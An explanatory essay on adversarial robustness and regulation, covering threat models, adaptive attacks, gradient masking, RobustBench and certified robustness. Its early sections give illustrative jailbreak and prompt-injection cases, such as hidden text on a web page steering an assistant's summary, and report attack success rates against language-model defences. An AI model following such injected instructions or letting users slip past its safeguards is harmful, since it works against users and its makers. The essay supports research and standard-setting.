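# Can a standard measure the robustness of AI systems against attackers?

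## Threat models, adaptive attackers and two kinds of requirement

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving as intended while someone tries to make it fail. The problem predates chatbots. Spammers learned early on to misspell the words that statistical filters looked for. In the early 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to a photograph could make an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) give the wrong label. Many defences followed, but attackers soon broke most of them.

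The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act gives no metric or threshold and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Whether such a standard could set a meaningful level of robustness depends on what a test against attackers can establish.

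### Three ways to make a system fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or chosen to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, collected harmless examples from users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The app misclassified a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and the people who fooled it presumably knew nothing about machine learning. Researchers usually study a subtler version, in which the attacker takes a picture that the classifier gets right and alters its pixels by amounts that a person would hardly notice.

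A jailbreak is a user's input that gets past a language model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. For a harmless analogy, suppose a publisher's chatbot is told never to reveal how a novel ends. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The reader then asks for a classroom quiz on the last chapter, with answers, and the chatbot includes the murderer's name.

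In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for somebody else. For example, a cook asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, and the page's owner has added an invisible line telling any AI system to praise the owner's saucepans, so the summary includes an advertisement. The attacker here is an outsider acting against the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user acts against the system's maker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retests twelve language-model defences, draws the same distinction.

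### Writing the attacker down

The claim "our filter is robust" can be checked only if it comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and may change, and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because it is unclear which attacks count against it.

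Here is one for a spam filter. It builds on a scenario that Gilmer and colleagues sketch, with invented figures for the budget.

- Wants: an advertisement in the inbox, in a form the recipient can read. Any wording that gets through will do. Making the filter block a genuine letter is of no use to this attacker.
- Knows: what kind of model the filter uses, which features of a message it looks at and how the provider trained it, but not the current values of its parameters.
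- Can access: a few accounts at the same mail provider, so that the attacker can send test messages and see which folder they land in. The filter's internal score stays out of reach.
- May change: the wording, spelling, layout, sender's address and pictures, so long as the offer survives. The attacker has no original message to stay close to, and can compose the whole thing from scratch.
- Can spend: 10,000 test messages and one programmer's week.

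A tester could disprove the claim that fewer than one in a hundred of that attacker's campaigns gets through. Changing a line in the attacker's description changes the claim. Most filters would look better, for example, if the attacker had ten test messages instead of 10,000. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, notes that attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly, and gives the example of a hidden backdoor and a sticker that degrades a robot's work.

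### Robust accuracy and the allowed set

For a classifier, the line about what the attacker may change has an exact form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attach to each input a set of allowed changes. Write S(x) for all the versions of input x that the attacker may submit, the unchanged x among them, and let y be the right answer. The robust accuracy of a classifier f is then

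$$R(S) = \Pr\big[\, f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x) \,\big],$$

where the probability runs over inputs drawn from the data. A single bad version of a picture is enough to lose that picture.

Let T be a larger set that contains all of S. If the classifier gets a picture right on all of T, it also gets it right on all of S, so robust accuracy R(T) can't be higher than R(S). When S contains only the unchanged input, R(S) is ordinary accuracy. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white and the attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. A robust accuracy percentage therefore means little unless S is stated with it.

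The effect is large in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack. Gilmer and colleagues then let the attacker change the background freely, but not the digit's strokes or the area close to them. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

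Gilmer and colleagues complain that well over fifty defence papers had defined S as small pixel changes without naming a real attacker who needed them. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes match real threats badly, but defend testing against them because a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Both points seem right, so testing robustness to small changes is useful for ruling systems out but nearly useless for approving them.

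Researchers have not agreed on an S for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that any text might draw out a harmful answer, so researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unbounded. The formula's y is also missing, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Testers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which the attacker gets what he wanted.

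### What a failed attack shows

Even with S fixed, nobody can usually compute R(S), because the set holds far too many versions to try. Testers search it. Suppose a tester attacks a thousand pictures and fools the classifier on a hundred. Robust accuracy on those pictures is then at most 90%. It may be 90%, or 40%, or zero, since a better search might turn up changes that this one missed. An attack that fails gives an upper bound on robustness, and a proof that no change in S alters the answer gives a lower bound:

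$$\text{share with a proof} \;\le\; R(S) \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}.$$

The upper bound on the digit network's accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger. With the same network and the same limit of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy against a one-step attack, 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% when the 100-step attack also had 20 random starting points. Because its attack was too weak, an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy against changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, which the grey-picture argument rules out.

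If one attack fools the classifier on a tenth of the pictures and another fools it on a different tenth, robust accuracy is at most 80%. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to count a picture as a failure if any attack succeeds on it. Almost all testing gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a legal guarantee of a minimum level requires a lower bound.

### Accidents and attackers

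Engineers also use "robustness" to mean the ability to cope with noise, fog, a worn camera or a change in the population. Tamponi and colleagues call this natural robustness, as distinct from adversarial robustness. An average error rate measures it well. If the test data resemble the conditions of use and the system errs on 1% of them, it will err on about 1% of cases in use, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise.

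An attacker searches for inputs that make a system fail and can reuse them. If a spam filter wrongly passes one message in a hundred, a spammer who finds such a message can send it to a million people, and nearly every copy will get through. Rare failures also have little effect on an average. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million trials. An attacker who searches for that failure may find it in an afternoon.

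Conversely, a classifier that is right for every change in S is also right for a random change from S, but this guarantee doesn't extend outside S. Gilmer and colleagues found many defences that improved resistance to small changes but made more errors on ordinary pictures, which makes them easier to defeat for an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until one fails. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sets the rule that nobody may present a result against random corruption as a result against an adaptive adversary.

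### The defender moves first

After a company releases a system, attackers can study it for as long as they like. This order matters because, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, if the attacker had to commit to a method first, the defender could collect samples of the attack and train on them. Any method that ignores the defender's model produces inputs of a recognisable kind, but there is no fixed kind to recognise once the method depends on the model.

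A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. A benchmark of static attacks can greatly overstate robustness because the attacker cannot respond to the defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against static injections let up to 50% of attacks through when the attacker could watch the outcome and revise. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a static attack on the model Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any defence would have earned a near-perfect score. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), such benchmarks measured resistance to a known set of attacks, which people mistook for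 resistance to attackers.

A detector can do well on average, ranking unsafe inputs above safe ones across a fixed test set, while an attacker alters single inputs to fall below its alarm threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector of unsafe inputs and tests it against an attack. On one small Llama model, the attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests and the detector flagged none of them, though the attack targeted only the model's refusals. Some defences are more resistant. *AutoDojo* describes two that track the source of each piece of information as immune to rewording alone, provided their policies are written correctly.

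Under an old security principle, a tester should assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except a secret key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883, when he required that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and add that anything the defender keeps secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers meet these conditions if the defender draws new ones at each use, but not if the same number is added to every output, because an attacker can work it out and subtract it.

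The principle covers the design, but how much effort to allow the attacker is more contested. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they consider a defence insecure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not add robustness. Gilmer and colleagues are more willing to limit the attacker, since a social network might ban someone at the first forbidden upload. That limit seems fair as long as the bans work, but the banning is then part of the defence, so the tester has to attack it too.

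### Performance requirements and process requirements

Safety rules come in two forms. One is the performance requirement, which sets the level a product must reach on a stated measure but lets the manufacturer choose how to reach it. In a crash test, for example, a car hits a barrier at a set speed with instrumented dummies in the seats, and the forces on the dummies must stay under set limits. Those limits are the acceptance criterion, the level that counts as a pass.

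A process requirement specifies what a producer must do and document, but sets no fixed level of performance. Under a food-safety plan, for example, a factory lists the hazards in its production, decides at which steps to control them, monitors those steps and records what it did when something went wrong. The plan will contain figures such as a cooking temperature, but the rule sets no maximum number of cases of food poisoning.

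A crash test can carry a pass mark because collisions obey the same physics every year. Manufacturers may tune a car to the test, which is a real weakness, but nobody redesigns the barrier to defeat one particular car. Attackers do adapt their methods to defeat a particular AI system. A process requirement can take this into account by demanding adaptive attacks, perhaps from outsiders, but it can't ensure that those attacks are any good. Carlini and colleagues attach a long checklist to their advice and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, while some of the strongest defences of the time missed several.

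A regulator who receives a robustness figure or a file of documented tests should ask what the tester held fixed: the version of the system, its settings, and the set S or whatever stands in for it. The regulator should also ask who chose the attacks, since a developer can pick ones that the product already withstands, and how much effort went into the testing, measured in queries, computing time or days of skilled work.

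The last is how long the result stays valid. A result can become outdated because the system changes, and Rando and colleagues complain that companies update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell which version a result describes. It can also become outdated without any change to the system, because someone has found a better attack. When a defence claimed 99% accuracy and later work brought it down to 80%, Carlini and colleagues want everyone to cite the 80%, because in their view the 99% was never true.

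## Image classifiers: broken defences and a fixed benchmark

Robustness is easiest to measure in image classifiers. Each picture has one right answer, a formula can define the allowed changes, and a tester can attack thousands of pictures with little computation. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object. The attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255, or about 0.031. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but 0.00% under attack at this limit.

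### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject these pictures instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three attackers. One did not know a detector existed, one knew everything about it, and one knew its design and training method but not its parameters.

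One of the detectors was a classifier trained to sort handwritten digits into eleven categories, zero to nine and "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the pictures from the attacker who didn't know about it. The fully informed attacker beat it every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, for which its inventors had made no claims, this kind of detector had to reject 40% of unaltered pictures to catch 70% of attacks.

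Against the informed attacker, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as digits. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combinations of defences were not much harder to beat than their parts. These combinations would still have easily satisfied a rule requiring several layers of protection.

### How a defence hides the gradient

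Many of the defences that came next failed for the same reason, which takes some explaining. A classifier gives every category a score. From these scores the attacker computes a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for every colour value in the picture, whether raising it slightly would push the loss up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many small steps in the direction that the gradient indicates:

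$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ is the right answer, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the size of a step. If a value falls outside the allowed set $S$, the projection moves it back to the edge.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. Both 0.52 and 0.521 become 0.5, so a tiny nudge changes nothing. The computed gradient is therefore zero, PGD never moves, and the defence looks perfect. But the attacker's limit allows a change of 0.031, which is enough to raise 0.52 to 0.551, and that rounds to 0.6. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, more than three times the limit. The pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and some are now easier to reach, but the usual method no longer finds them. This effect is called gradient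 masking.

The attacker can get around this by approximating the gradient. He puts the picture through the rounding as usual to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding left every value unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it over many steps still makes the classifier fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, introduces this method and also deals with two other ways of masking a gradient. If a defence makes random changes to the picture, the gradient from a single run is misleading, so the attacker averages over many runs. If it sends the picture through a long loop of calculations, the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up, and the attacker has to reformulate the problem without the loop.

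Athalye and his co-authors examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defences depended on masked gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with training on attacks, it scored 80% on CIFAR-10 in its inventors' test. Athalye and his co-authors used a smooth approximation of this stepped encoding to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%.

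The original paper's own results showed that the true figure could not have been 80%. Altered pictures made for a different network had brought accuracy down to 67%, and an attacker who can see inside a model can do anything that an outsider can. Something is also wrong with the test if one large step works better than many small ones, if random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the picture without limit. A standard could require all of these checks with little extra work, though they won't catch every case of masking.

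### Training on attacks

The defence that largely survived is adversarial training. The idea was a few years old by 2017, when Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses. The developer looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the worst version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

The developer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures to find versions that the network gets wrong, then adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on them. This takes a lot of computing because every training step includes a full attack.

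The method adds nothing between the picture and the network that could hide the gradient. Mądry and colleagues also argued that it should hold up against attacks they hadn't tried. When they started PGD from many random points, the highest loss it found was about the same each time. This suggested that no other attack relying on gradients would find a much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all of them. Their experiments support this hypothesis but don't prove it.

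Adversarial training has held up well. Athalye and his co-authors tried to refute the claims for it and couldn't. In their tests, the adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. By late 2020, after nearly three more years of better attacks, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed the adversarial training paper's entry at 44.04%. By comparison, thermometer encoding had lost 50 points in a single paper. Adding it to adversarial training also made a network weaker, with 30% accuracy, than adversarial training alone. The encoding's inventors had trained the combined network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network wasn't trained on the strong attacks it would later face.

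### Thirteen more defences

Researchers took the criticism seriously. Almost no defence papers tested an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had solved the problem by picking thirteen defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They got around all of them.

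The table below lists four defences from the two studies, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255. The first two rows come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and the others from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | Robust accuracy claimed | After a tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
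| PixelDefend | Repaints the picture to look more typical before classifying it | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many yes-or-no classifiers, so that a few may err | 57% | under 5% |

k-Winners-Take-All was designed to make the gradient useless to attackers, and its inventors tested it with attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps in the model's output. Their attack broke the defence in 100 steps.

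Two of the claims were suspicious before anyone ran an attack. The defence with error-correcting codes was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Its code masked the gradient by chaining together several numerically unstable operations, although its inventors took the falling accuracy curve as evidence that it did not. Another defence was reported to have over 75% accuracy on digits when the attacker could rewrite 55 pixels, although 25 are enough to make people read a different digit. A regulator could reject claims like these by reading the threat model.

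Most of the failures were harder to spot from a report. One group had trained several networks to disagree with each other and claimed 48.4% accuracy at a smaller limit of 0.01. They had run PGD, as a checklist would require, but for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it to 10%, repeating the attack from new starting points to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack to zero. A compliance file would have listed all of these attacks under much the same heading.

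Tramèr and colleagues at first expected another defence to hold, and wrote that its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". The defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each category, and its inventors had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack. But that attack tried to fool all the detectors when it needed to fool only one. Fixing this cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another.

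All thirteen defences failed, which is striking even though the sample wasn't random. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and say they reported every one they selected, including those that failed in similar ways. All but one of the groups that invented the defences replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. The attacks needed no new techniques, so the inventors could have found them. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that is right, a standard can't simply name the attack that a product must withstand.

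### A test with fixed settings

A month later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks automatically. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and differ in the loss they try to increase. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier put a picture in another category. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and measures the effect on the classifier's scores. It doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

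The tester sets only the limit on changes to a picture. All other settings stay the same for every model and every collection of pictures, so testers aren't tempted to stop after ten steps. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one attack worked well on each classifier.

In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues run a shortened version of AutoAttack on a defended network that classifies 46 of 50 pictures correctly. An ordinary PGD attack leaves 29 correct. The first part of AutoAttack leaves 27, and the second part fools the network on one of those, leaving 26, or 52%. The same network scores 59.53% on the full test, so fifty pictures are too few for a reliable estimate.

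RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published defences that meet three conditions. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same answer each time it sees the same picture, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions match the three kinds of gradient masking from 2018 almost exactly. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break them often only make gradient attacks harder. They make an exception for defences that come with a proof, such as randomised smoothing, which adds noise on purpose. For the remaining models, they think one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without a tailored attack.

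RobustBench's fixed test is compatible with the finding that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because that finding was about defences of any design and RobustBench restricts what people may submit. The people who run a benchmark can do this easily, but a regulator who did it would be banning whole families of products because they are hard to measure. That might be defensible for a border gate, but the regulator would need a better reason than convenience.

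Even within the restrictions, a fixed attack can miss weaknesses. RobustBench's late-2020 list has a network with the k-Winners-Take-All defence at 18.50%, while the tailored attack brought a different network with the same defence down to 0.16%. The maintainers warn that new defences may become overfitted to AutoAttack, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking gives both AutoAttack's figure and the best known one for each model.

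### The leaderboard today

The highest figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the table from Croce and colleagues is 73.71%. It belongs to a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 in a study of how far scaling can take robustness. The record seems to have stood since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used all 98 models in the ranking for this threat model, and none dates from after 2024.

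Bunzel, however, ranks a different network first. It has an add-on called MeanSparse and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues list it second, with 73.10%. Most likely, 75.28% is AutoAttack's own figure and 73.10% is the result of a stronger attack run later. MeanSparse modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal signals, and the network underneath appears to be the one listed at 73.71%. So the add-on looked like an improvement under the fixed test but a slight loss under the stronger attack. The table has a second such pair, with 71.07% for the plain network and 68.94% for the version with MeanSparse. If a law had set a pass mark of 75% under AutoAttack, the network with the add-on would have passed.

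Still, a drop of two points is much smaller than the collapses of 2018 and 2020. For networks that rely on adversarial training, later attacks seem to lower the fixed test's figure only slightly. That is an achievement, and the test is probably the closest thing machine learning has to a crash test against an attacker.

Progress has slowed, though. The best entry's accuracy rose almost 22 points in about three years, from 44.04% for the 2017 network to 65.87% in October 2020, but fewer than eight points in the next four years. Much of the gain came from larger networks and more training data. One group trained the same type of network with extra pictures and got 65.87%, compared with 57.14% without them. Another, in 2023, made its network two and a half times as deep and 1.6 times as wide, which raised accuracy from 67.31% to 70.69%. At that rate, reaching even 90% through scale looks expensive,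 let alone the levels that engineers expect of safety equipment. The best network still fails on more than a quarter of the pictures when an attacker makes changes that most people wouldn't notice.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compares the defended networks with undefended ones, which defence papers rarely do. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right and the MeanSparse network gets 93.6%, so MeanSparse makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs. The defended networks were on average 12 points less accurate than the best classifier, but only 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. More than half of the CIFAR-10 models had no exact match, but the average gap for those that did was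 nearly the same, at 7.9 points. A performance requirement for robustness would therefore also need a limit on how much ordinary accuracy a manufacturer may give up, and that limit would depend on how often attacks happen.

### Changing the attacker

All these figures are for one threat model. Its limit of 8/255, called an ℓ∞ limit, applies to each colour value separately. Another common limit, ℓ2, applies to the picture as a whole. The tester squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root, and on RobustBench the result may not exceed 0.5.

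Neither limit includes the other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If an attacker moves every one of them by 8/255, the ℓ2 total is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the ℓ2 limit. If he instead puts the whole ℓ2 allowance into one value, he can move it by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. So a high score under one limit guarantees nothing under the other. Against an attacker who may choose either, robust accuracy is at most the lower of the two scores and may be below both.

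Athalye and his co-authors noted in 2018 that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change. RobustBench keeps a separate list for each limit, and researchers train a separate network for each. One training recipe from 2023 appears on the ℓ∞ list with a network that scores 70.69% and on the ℓ2 list with another that scores 84.97%. Testing against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount requires another test, and *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* presents one called sparse-AutoAttack. A manufacturer can't build a different classifier for each kind of attacker, because it can't control which kind will attack.

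Croce and colleagues also tested a change that none of these limits covers. They ran four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network got 74.4% right. Three networks with adversarial training, which score between 49% and 60% on the ℓ∞ ranking, got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, and the one with the lowest ℓ∞ score did best of the three. No attacker chose the fog, and adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of noise, blur and weather in the same collection. But an attacker who is free to add fog could do at least this much damage, and against such an attacker the networks at the top of the ranking may be a worse choice than an undefended one.

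The figures also depend on the task. Bunzel's averages for the ranked models are 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100. The limit is the same and the methods are similar, but CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories instead of ten. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, researchers use half that limit, and the average is 46.7%. No single pass mark could apply to all image classifiers. Each use would need its own, with a limit that reflects what attackers can do there.

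The complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers seldom need small pixel changes applies to RobustBench. Its maintainers answer that they began with these changes because researchers had studied them most, and that they planned to move on to other kinds. This is reasonable, because a narrow problem lets researchers find out which claims are wrong before they take on stickers, odd angles and repainted signs. Before AutoAttack, a defence could be reported as having 57% accuracy under attack when the true figure was below 5%, and a mistake of that size is now much harder to make on this benchmark.

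The benchmark is weaker as a basis for regulation. A standard could adopt it now and get a figure that different laboratories can reproduce, but that figure would only measure how well a classifier copes with one mathematically convenient attacker. Buyers would still have to find out whether the attackers they face resemble it. By 2022 the maintainers had added lists for fog, blur and similar damage, but these involve no attacker. The narrow problem that the benchmark does cover remains unsolved after most of a decade of work.

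## Certified robustness and the ISO/IEC 24029 standards

A RobustBench score can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no change within the allowed set S alters the classifier's answer for a given picture. If the proof is correct, no later attack within S can change the answer for that picture, so the certificate provides the lower bound that a legal minimum needs. Its value to a regulator depends on which systems can have one and which changes it covers.

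### Bounding a network's outputs

Formal verification computes the range of outputs the network can produce from all the allowed inputs. If the correct category scores highest throughout that range, the attacker can't change the answer.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper limits for the values in each layer of the network from the limits of the layer before. Suppose an attacker can set two pixel values, a and b, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer adds them, so the sum u lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second layer subtracts a from u, and the method computes the limits of the result as 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If the network answers "stop sign" whenever the result is above 0.3, the method can't certify this picture. But u − a equals b, which is never below 0.4, so the attacker can't change the answer. The computed range is three times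 as wide as the true one because the method treats u and a as if they varied independently. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

Methods like this are conservative. They either prove that the network's answer can't change or give an inconclusive result, sometimes even when the network is robust. Exact methods always determine whether the network is robust by giving the whole network to a solver, but this can take far too long. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The solver may have to consider both cases for each unit whose input could be negative or positive, and thirty such units allow more than a billion combinations.

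Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even at that size, developers had to train the network in a way that limited what it could learn. Conservative methods worked on larger networks, but not on ones large enough to handle ImageNet. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, still consider these methods infeasible for complex networks or large inputs because of the time and memory they need.

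### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one and certifies the new one without analysing the network's internals. Others had proposed the idea before Cohen and colleagues, but with weaker guarantees. The method has four steps.

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
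2. Let the original network classify all the copies, and take the majority answer.
3. From the vote count, work out a lower bound p on the probability that a fresh noisy copy would get the majority answer. If p is not above one half, abstain.
4. Turn p into a radius R, within which the majority answer can't change.

With two classes, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of that distribution lies. For p = 0.9 this is about 1.28. If σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture less than 0.64 away, measured by the ℓ2 total of all the changes. With more than two classes, the general formula also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up:

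$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

In practice, Cohen and colleagues set q = 1 − p, as if all the votes not cast for the top class went to one other class. This gives the two-class formula again.

The proof depends on how much the vote can shift. When an attacker alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too, and most of it still overlaps with the old cloud. The attacker does best if the network's boundary between the two answers is flat and lies at right angles to the direction of the change. In that worst case, a change of size d reduces the majority's probability to

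$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.3 cuts the probability from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 cuts it to 50%, where the majority disappears. No real network loses votes faster than this, so the argument needs no assumptions about the network and works for networks of any size. It can't give a larger radius, because a network with that flat boundary would fail just beyond 0.64. Most networks are probably robust to somewhat larger changes, but the vote count alone isn't enough to prove it.

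### Why the samples limit the radius

Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so p must be estimated from a sample. If 90,000 out of 100,000 copies get the same answer, the true probability is at least about 0.897 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. Such a certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. That seems a minor weakness, since the tester chooses the error rate in advance, and Cohen and colleagues found that changing the rate had little effect on their results.

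The sample size has a larger effect on the maximum certifiable radius. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the true probability of that answer could still be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound at error rate α is p = α^(1/n). The radius therefore can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a classifier that gives every picture the same answer. The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

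| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

The last step multiplies the work by ten and adds 0.26 to the radius. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a graphics card of the time, so a million copies would have taken about 18 minutes. Adding more noise also enlarges the radius, which grows in proportion to σ, but heavy noise hides what is in the picture and the network starts to misclassify it.

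### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large. The table shows the best results from Cohen and colleagues, along with the same smoothed classifier's accuracy when nobody attacks.

| Pictures | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 77% |
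| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 14% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

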